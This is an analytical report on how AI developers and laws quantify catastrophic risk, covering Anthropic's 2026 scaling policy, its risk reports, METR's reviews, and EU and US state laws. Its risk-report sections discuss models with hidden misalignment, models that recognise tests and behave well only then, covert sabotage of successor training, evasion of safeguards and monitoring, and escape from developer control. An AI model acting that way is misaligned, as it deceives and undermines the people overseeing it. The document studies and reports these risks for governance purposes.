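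But the FTC's reported requests don't single out risk thresholds, so the inquiry is weak evidence that a numerical limit would have increased either company's legal risk. The FTC investigated both companies even though they define their limits mainly by capability.

### Ignorance, regulation and intent

Not knowing how large the risk is also gives companies an innocent reason to be vague. Even for ransom attacks, which are among the easier AI risks to quantify, SaferAI's estimates covered a very wide range. This uncertainty explains why a company wouldn't publish a precise estimate, but it is a weaker explanation for not publishing a range or a limit on acceptable risk, since a company can choose a limit before it knows whether it can meet it.

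In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and for independent testing of the most powerful models before release. This counts against the simplest version of pre-emption, in which companies make pledges so that no law follows, and fits better with a version in which they want to shape the law. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules shortly before selling shares to the public. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax, so there was little strict federal regulation on the way for companies to pre-empt.

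Pledges can also bring regulation closer. Wildeford argues that voluntary practices often become law once companies have shown that they work, as happened in aviation, and that a company that abandons a pledge may provoke public anger and government action. California based its frontier AI law partly on the companies' own frameworks. This only partly counters Campos's 2023 warning that lawmakers would settle for the weak version of responsible scaling, because a law that copies vague frameworks may be vague too.

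The older cases show an incentive to be vague, but an incentive isn't evidence that any particular company acted on it. Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with the law, which may be meant to limit its legal exposure or just to let it revise its voluntary policy more freely. When xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, it may have wanted to avoid another embarrassing comparison or realised that the limits measured little. Showing intent would require more direct evidence, such as a draft framework from which lawyers had removed a figure, or a company's statement to legislators that its pledge made a proposed law unnecessary. GM's instruction to avoid the word "defect" is evidence of this kind. No comparable document about an AI company's risk threshold appears to be public, although an investigation with the power to demand internal records could find one.

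### Protecting honest estimates

If legal exposure discourages companies from estimating risk, lawmakers could reduce that exposure. Explaining the economics to jurors may not be enough. In a further experiment, Viscusi (2002) gave mock jurors instructions designed to produce efficient awards, but the jurors were unwilling or unable to follow them.

He proposed a safe harbour for car companies instead. A company would qualify if it followed the government's procedures for analysing regulations and used the government's value of a life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could present the analysis in its defence, but the victims' lawyers couldn't introduce it. If the analysis showed that the feature was worthwhile and the company had still left it out, the company would lose the protection. In a stronger version, companies would submit their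 analyses to the Department of Transportation for approval.

This would be harder to apply to AI, because governments have no standard method for estimating a model's risk and no agreed limit to compare it with. When estimates are as uncertain as SaferAI's, a company could choose favourable assumptions, report a low risk and claim immunity. Keeping the analysis from victims would also hide errors like GM's undervaluing of lives.

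A narrower protection might avoid some of these problems. A law could stop courts from treating the mere existence of a risk estimate as grounds for punitive damages, while still letting victims use the estimate to show that the company made a careless decision. The protection could apply only to companies that published the estimate and its assumptions before release and let outside experts examine the evidence behind it. A company that concealed a worse estimate would get no protection, and victims could claim compensation in every case.

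## Anthropic's 2026 policy and its risk reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which loosened its earlier commitments. It publicly argued that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of the old thresholds, that governments were slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It didn't mention lawsuits as a reason. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on how much risk its models pose, with verdicts such as "low" and "very low".

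### From a promise to a recommendation

Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had promised safeguards that would reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 still matches safeguards to capability thresholds, but in two separate lists. One sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk low but won't commit to following alone.

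The two lists are similar for dangers that models already pose. If a model can help people with an undergraduate science degree make known types of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep its existing filters and security measures, and expects these to satisfy the industry recommendation. The lists differ much more for a model that can automate AI research. The industry recommendation is to have security that even well-resourced attackers would struggle to defeat, and a strong argument that a malicious employee with full access couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list consists of ambitious security research, detailed logs of its development work, tests of the model's behaviour and attempts to break its own safeguards.

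Anthropic turns parts of its own list into dated goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals aren't binding, but the company publicly grades itself on them. In February it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outside researchers in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the outside researchers' findings over nearly five months. Such goals commit the company to particular work rather than to a level of safety, so it could meet all of them while the risk from its models rose, if capabilities grew faster than safeguards.

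The policy keeps one conditional promise to pause. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk. The promise would not require Anthropic to pause in a close race, though it could still choose to.

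### Numbers in the current version

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic last updated its policy page. Its most precise passage defines when AI has automated AI research. One test is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's hardware growth and better methods together equal a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the pace, the increase in one year would be 81-fold (nine times nine).

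These figures define a capability threshold. Neither the industry recommendations nor the rules for risk reports include a figure for acceptable risk. The recommendations instead call for a "strong argument" that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic wrote that it couldn't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. It also conceded that developers might differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggested that outside bodies should judge the arguments.

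Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe has also become less precise. In 2023 the company defined it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition now covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and includes no figures. Readers can therefore infer less from a "low" risk of catastrophe about disasters that kill only thousands than they could have in 2023.

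Anthropic's website describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the policy does not require quantification. Each report must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic therefore assesses the risk before deciding how much is acceptable. GovAI's researchers hoped to prevent this by having companies set a limit in advance. Anthropic must still publish its reasoning, apart from redactions.

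### Why Anthropic gave up firm thresholds

The main example in Anthropic's explanation is biology, where it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

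This undermined the original plan. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. It added stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but Karnofsky wrote that it still had no compelling evidence of high risk nine months later.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements at the higher thresholds, which implied protecting its models' weights from the most capable state hackers. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND called the strongest protection "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

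Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as much. Staff knew that declaring a threshold crossed could be extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, would do the public little good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, but he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. GovAI, in its mixed assessment of the rewrite, counted this in its favour.

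The pressure could have affected Anthropic's decisions, but outsiders can't check whether it did. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as crossing the threshold would have required.

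Karnofsky concluded that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy had pushed many teams at Anthropic to work together on filters that are hard to trick, and he doubted they would have done so otherwise. The goal of stopping state hackers had not created the same urgency, because nobody knew how to reach it. He also expected staff to write more honestly about risk when a pause did not depend on what they wrote.

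Critics thought the company had given up too much. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of nine Anthropic decisions he criticized. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the rewrite gave the company flexibility it needed, and listed sacrifices it had made for safety, such as supporting California's AI law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these sacrifices were real, but did not agree with all of the reply and still considered the company's safety culture inadequate.

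A commenter on LessWrong raised a more basic objection with Hubinger, who had defended the old policy as clear about when Anthropic would pause. The commenter argued that a company hasn't committed itself to a pause if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection in his account of the rewrite, where he wrote that he had first pushed for the new version in February 2025 and that the process had been long and laborious. His account shows that the old policy was hard to revise. But Anthropic did revise it before the promise to pause became burdensome, so the difficulty didn't protect that promise, which outsiders cared about most.

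### Whether a risk limit would relieve the pressure

A numerical limit on risk would remove one cause of the pressure Karnofsky described. Under a capability threshold, staff have to decide whether a model has crossed it, even if the evidence is ambiguous. If they were estimating risk instead, they could assign, for example, a 40% chance that the model has the capability and factor that probability into the risk estimate.

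The larger cause would remain, because so much would still depend on one finding. In an invented example, a company must pause for three months, at a cost of $1 billion a month, if its risk exceeds 0.1% a year. Its staff estimate the risk at 0.11%. Lowering that estimate by less than a tenth would save the company $3 billion. Nobody could prove the staff wrong, since even SaferAI's estimates for ransom attacks were uncertain by a factor of 14. The pressure would have moved from judging what the model can do to choosing assumptions.

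A company could reduce the pressure to lower its risk estimate by making the consequences gradual. Suppose that instead of pausing at 0.1%, it had to spend an extra $10 million on safeguards for every 0.01 percentage points of estimated risk. Lowering the estimate from 0.11% to 0.10% would then save only $10 million. But this rule sets no upper limit on risk, so the company would still need one for the worst risks, and the temptation to lower the estimate would return near that limit. It could have outsiders make the estimate in those cases.

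Numbers would also make the pressure easier to notice. If a company with a limit of 0.1% published estimates of 0.09%, 0.095% and 0.098% for three models in a row, readers would have good reason to be suspicious. They couldn't see that pattern if the company had only rated each model's risk as "low".

Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic consequences. This probably makes honest reports more likely, but it also means that the company only has to explain itself after a bad finding.

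### Absolute and relative risk

The new policy also lets Anthropic justify a release by its relative risk as well as its absolute risk. Absolute risk is the danger that a company's models pose after safeguards, whatever other companies do. A company can defend a release on absolute grounds if this risk is small enough. Relative risk, which Anthropic calls marginal risk, is what the models add to the danger that other companies' models create anyway. Even when the total danger is high, a company can defend a release on relative grounds if withdrawing its model would barely reduce that danger and the model brings enough benefits.

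Anthropic argues for considering relative risk because, if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In 2023 it had refused to treat competitors' models as part of the normal background risk.

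Relative risk is a weak standard when every company relies on it. For example, three companies might offer equally capable models, and the chance of a catastrophe might be 1% a year with all three models available, 0.95% with two, 0.9% with one, and zero with none. Each company would add only 0.05 percentage points to the risk its rivals already create, so all three would meet a relative limit of 0.1%, even though together they cause the whole 1%. All three would fail an absolute limit of 0.1%, because any one of the models would create a 0.9% risk by itself.

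Anthropic has set rules to limit its use of the relative argument. It must analyse absolute risk in every risk report and acknowledge when that risk is significant. If it relies partly on a relative argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one designated officer normally approve the report, but if the relative argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it as well.

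Anthropic has to provide the extra analysis only when it determines that the industry's absolute risk is "high", and the policy doesn't define "high" with a number. A number would be especially useful here because the board, the Trust and the public would then know when to expect the fuller explanation.

### How the August 2026 report arrived at "low"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and one the company calls Model 2. Its most formal argument concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings. The worry is that a model used inside an AI company could commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how the company trains its next model, and so make a later catastrophe much more likely.

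The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still support the lower rating. The wording dates from a trial run in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". These phrases rank the levels of risk, but they don't show whether "low" is twice as risky as "very low" or a hundred times.

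Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the verdict from eight main claims, which it also states in words. The table paraphrases six of them.

| Claim about the models | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| They have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| They have a severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour generally | Very unlikely |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from that kind of misalignment | Somewhat likely |
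| Harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about | Low |
| Harm from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right dangers and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

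Anthropic supports "very unlikely" in the second row with four weaker judgements. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of these models' behaviour each led it to judge severe hidden misalignment "unlikely". It judged this "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, and reached the same judgement from a review of how it trained these models.

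Whether four such judgements add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is what someone who began with an open mind, at 50%, would conclude from that evidence alone. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, we can multiply the odds:

(20/80) × (35/65) × (35/65) × (20/80) ≈ 0.018,

which is a probability of about 1.8%. But they might share a flaw. If all of Anthropic's models had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, the good record of earlier models and the good results of the current ones would be the same mistake made twice. In the worst case, four pieces of evidence would be worth no more than the best of them, and the probability would be 20%. Anthropic does list the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes among the limitations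 of its argument.

The difference carries through to the risk of catastrophe. If "somewhat likely" means that safeguards work 60% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that the models have strong covert abilities, the two versions give:

1.8% × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.14%

20% × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6%

These numbers are invented, and the steps are probably related, since a model that is good at acting covertly would also be better at evading safeguards. But both results fit the words in the table, and people could reasonably call either one low. If Anthropic had given a range for each word, readers could see which result it meant and which judgement mattered most.

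The report has also exposed mistakes that outsiders would otherwise have missed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in one of its filters for eleven months, and it retrospectively raised its earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other disclosures, including a case of agents having unmonitored access to sensitive resources. He had been sceptical of risk reports and now says he was wrong.

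### METR's reviews

In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

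METR therefore agreed with the conclusion but doubted much of the argument for it. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities is also short-lived, because each new model may not have those limits.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, so their criticism was published, but readers can't know whether Anthropic would have vetoed or redacted a harsher review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to act as a check, and that the company could withdraw its access at any time. The criticism in the October review is some evidence against the charge of closeness, but it doesn't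 address Anthropic's ability to withdraw access.

METR saw much more material for two publications on automated research in November. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Karnofsky had felt pressure over this kind of finding. The finding doesn't show that pressure influenced Anthropic, because much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

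Readers can't examine most of that evidence. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it is a poor reason to leave out a probability, which would reveal far less to a competitor than the evidence behind it.

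The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even a few months ahead. The first point is a reason to make claims more precise, but the second means that a precise figure could suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

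### Personal estimates of extinction

Individuals at Anthropic have been more willing to give numbers, though for a different risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, now the company's alignment science lead, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger had co-written an internal review of the 2025 trial report, which gave a verdict of "very low".

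The two are compatible because a risk report covers one company's existing models, while Hubinger's estimate covers a decade in which many companies will build much more powerful ones. If the annual risk of extinction doubled every year and added up to 10% over ten years, it would be only about 0.01% in the first year, which someone could honestly call low, and about 5% in the last. If the annual risk were constant, however, it would be about 1% from the start, a hundred times higher. Hubinger's description of current models suggests that he expects the danger to grow, but the word "low" doesn't show how small he thinks it is now.

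The harms differ too. The misalignment rating covers sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and that catastrophe need not cause extinction. The two risks therefore overlap. If a current model secretly interfered with the training of its successors, and those successors caused a disaster in 2033, the disaster would count towards the ten-year estimate, but the interference would belong in a 2026 risk report.

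In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to the idea that AI has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, like a roll of the dice, and argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a good reason not to quote 10% as if it were a property of the technology, but forecasters can still make estimates that depend on stated choices. For example, they could give 15% if companies keep racing and 4% if governments require outside testing.

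A ten-year extinction estimate is also the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor considered too unreliable for policy. The questions in a risk report are narrower, and Anthropic has test results that bear on many of them. It could ask the staff who write and review each report for their probabilities and publish the range alongside the verdict. If one reviewer's "low" meant 0.01% and another's meant 1%, the board would know about the disagreement before relying on the verdict.

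## What European and American law asks developers to quantify

Anthropic rates its risks as "low" or "very low", and the laws that apply or will soon apply to it in Europe and the United States don't require anything more precise. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm but allows developers to give them in words. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety frameworks but largely let them choose the contents. None of these texts appears to set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

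### Risk estimates under the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

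For each systemic risk, a company that signs the chapter agrees to:

1. estimate the probability and severity of harm, using methods that are at least state of the art;
2. define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached;
3. explain how the tiers show whether the risk is acceptable, and apply them with a safety margin;
4. continue developing, selling or using the model only if this process shows that the risks are acceptable.

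A company may include risk estimates in the definition of a tier but doesn't have to. The Code therefore requires a risk estimate and capability thresholds, but not a risk threshold.

The estimate can be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The chapter's examples are a single score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. A company can therefore comply by using "unlikely", the word Campos objected to in 2023. A single score is even less informative, because "moderate" could describe either a likely small harm or an unlikely disaster.

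Other parts of the chapter are hard to comply with unless the company uses numbers. It must decide whether each systemic risk, and its overall systemic risk, is acceptable. To judge the overall risk, it could combine probabilities for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it can't add ratings such as "unlikely", "low" and "moderate".

The safety margin also needs a unit, which can be a test score. The chapter mentions the accuracy of past assessments as a factor the margin should take into account. For example, a company might place a tier at 80% of the tasks in a hacking test. If users of its earlier models had typically found ways to raise the models' scores by 15 percentage points after release, the company could act at 65% instead. But it still wouldn't know how much risk the 15 points removed.

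Before release, the company must send the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, a detailed justification of its decision, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are useful even without numbers. If a company wrote that its argument depended on nobody finding a reliable way around its biology filter, the AI Office would know to look for such a workaround.

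The Georgetown research centre CSET points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must define it in advance, which stops them from adjusting it just before a release. That protection is incomplete because a company can change its tiers by updating its framework, as long as it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. A template framework from METR (2025), based mainly on the chapter, combines sample wording with placeholders for the company to fill in. METR notes that the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

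### Drafting, signatories and enforcement

The drafters had already left the acceptable level of risk to companies before the final version. According to a legal summary from Lexis+, a draft from early 2025 asked developers to define their own criteria and sort risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers, and gave them flexibility in how they met the safety objectives. The introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the drafters refined the commitments after feedback but kept the objectives. The chairs later wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but did not name quantification among them.

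In June 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reported on a meeting, held outside the drafting process, where specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society discussed standard risk tiers for AI. It concluded that quantitative tiers clarify how a dangerous capability relates to expected harm, and that systematic qualitative modelling should apply "where quantitative approaches fail". The Code is more permissive because a company can choose a qualitative approach without first showing that a quantitative one fails.

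The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods could make the Code stricter over time. If most developers adopted quantified risk models like SaferAI's, a developer that still reported risk only as "moderate" might struggle to argue that its method met the standard. It could reply that the same paragraph of the Code expressly allows qualitative estimates. The AI Office could settle the question through guidance, without new legislation. The chairs recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

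Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that refuse must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that they do. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), predicted that the Code would probably make companies' practices safer.

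The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. No penalty over a developer's risk estimates appears to be public yet, so it is unclear how good a qualitative estimate has to be.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

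*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

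Suppose two companies have models that could each help someone kill 60 people. One company estimates the chance of this at 1 in 10 a year, and the other at 1 in 100,000. The law sets no maximum probability, and it doesn't forbid either company from releasing its model. The American nuclear safety goals, by contrast, limited the annual risk to people near a plant without first defining how many deaths make a catastrophe.

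The definition of severity applies to each incident separately, so it would exclude 4,000 deaths if a model contributed to a hundred incidents that each killed 40 people. It also puts 51 deaths and 5 million deaths in the same category, although a company should accept a far lower probability of the second.

The law sets no minimum probability, though the word "material" might imply one. In US securities cases, courts judge whether an uncertain event is material to investors by weighing its probability against its size. By that test, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not. Californian courts may or may not adopt this reading. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

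California's law mainly requires large developers to publish a framework. According to the California Legislature's official digest, a large developer must write and implement one that "describes how" it approaches certain matters, including using national and international standards, setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and applying safeguards. A developer could comply by describing an approach that uses no numbers. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, but the law doesn't require these assessments to include probabilities.

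Companies may even be legally safer describing risk in words than in numbers. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company published an estimate of 0.01% when its own staff had calculated 1%, the state could prove the statement false fairly easily. If the company had called the risk "low" instead, the state would have more trouble, because the company could argue that 1% is low. The exception should protect a company that published an honest but mistaken estimate, although the company might have to go to court to show that the exception applies.

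### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common subjects. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

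An earlier version of the New York bill came closest to setting a likelihood. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes its standard for liability, that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as narrower than California's. A court would use this phrase to decide who was to blame for a harm, and it doesn't limit how much risk a developer may take. If it did, and if "probable" meant more likely than not, a 40% chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable.

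Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 describes a similar requirement for annual audits of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. It would have begun in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law omitted it.

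How much an audit of this kind can establish depends on what the company promised. Consider three sentences from an invented framework:

- "We will run our virology test before every release." The auditor can check the dates of the tests and the releases, and find a breach if one is missing.
- "We will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." The auditor can check whether someone made and recorded a decision about safeguards, but can hardly show that they were inappropriate, because the framework gives no standard to compare them with.
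- "We will release a model only if we estimate the annual risk of a catastrophe at no more than 0.1%." The auditor can find the estimate, see whether the company ignored unwelcome evidence, and calculate whether the result stays under 0.1% with other reasonable assumptions.

An audit might be worth having even with the second sentence. It could reveal that the company made the decision after the release, or that staff who objected never received an answer. But a company could pass every year while taking more and more risk. With the third sentence, the auditor can test more, but not whether the estimate is accurate.

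Stelling and her SaferAI colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million under California's law for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The dispute over OpenAI's safeguard clause shows that this ambiguity can matter in practice.

### Anthropic's legally binding document

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, writing that the law would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and other frontier companies already followed, and citing its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. It added that all developers of covered models would now "be legally held to this standard".

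But Anthropic didn't submit its detailed, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework under the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose legally binding commitments were vague. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the policy, because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She concludes that Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments" and expects other companies to do the same.

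When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it distinguished the framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a voluntary account of best practice that could go beyond the law or differ from it. This is reasonable in principle, because a company that wants to try an ambitious safeguard may be reluctant to promise it if an honest failure would break the law.

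The evidence suggests that a law of this kind favors developers whose frameworks promise little, because such frameworks are harder to violate. But the charge that the law led Anthropic to promise less is only partly right. None of the company's safety promises were enforceable under this law before 2026, so even a framework that promised little added some legal obligation.

The fine alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's choice. Gallagher reports that the company's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion, a rate of about $1 million every 26 minutes. Damage to its reputation, or lawsuits in which plaintiffs cite a violation as evidence of carelessness, could cost far more. Anthropic may also have wanted to be able to revise its policy quickly.

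Making the Responsible Scaling Policy legally binding might not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause either. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the promise anyway. A binding policy would have mattered more if Anthropic had broken the promise while it was still in force.

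### Whether the law should prescribe more

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump administration, sees the lack of detail in SB 53 as arguably a strength. As Gallagher summarises his view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. Anthropic has made a similar argument. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in 2025, when New York was debating the RAISE Act, that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency and not be "overly prescriptive".

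SaferAI's cyberattack risk models support this concern, since one of their two benchmarks had probably become too easy for the leading AI models within months. A law that named that benchmark would have required companies to keep running a test that everyone passed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) finds that even a leading developer's proposal, OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, includes some requirements that rely on evaluation methods and metrics that don't yet exist.

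Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. She compares AI with American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards that companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to develop ways to achieve them. Clark's opposition to prescriptive state laws is therefore compatible with quite demanding regulation.

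Accounting is also a good example of a law that requires a method without fixing a number. The rules don't tell a bank how much money it may lose on bad loans. They do require it to estimate its losses, disclose the estimate and follow a method that an auditor can check. A law on AI could similarly require each developer to publish:

- the event it is assessing and the period covered, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people within a year;
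- a range for the probability, with and without the model;
- the method, the main assumptions and the people who made the estimate;
- any change since the previous estimate, and the reason for it.

None of this would prescribe which test the company uses or how much risk it accepts, so it largely avoids Ball's objection. Companies would also update their estimates with each new model, in keeping with his point about the pace of change. A government could require all this even if it is too early to rely on the estimates.

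The analogy is weaker for checking the estimates. A bank soon finds out how many borrowers failed to repay, and can correct its method. An AI developer gets no such feedback on its estimates of catastrophe. Companies might therefore comply with little effort by publishing extremely wide ranges or copying one another's figures. A regulator could respond by also requiring estimates for smaller, more frequent incidents, which it could compare with what happened.

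Politics may be a bigger obstacle than method. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest bills that resembled industry practice became law. This fits Campos's prediction that lawmakers would settle for weak versions of the companies' frameworks, although the ambitious bills may have failed for other reasons, such as cost or opposition from smaller companies.

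*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in AI regulation. The first is the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks".

### Anthropic's October bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable and imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

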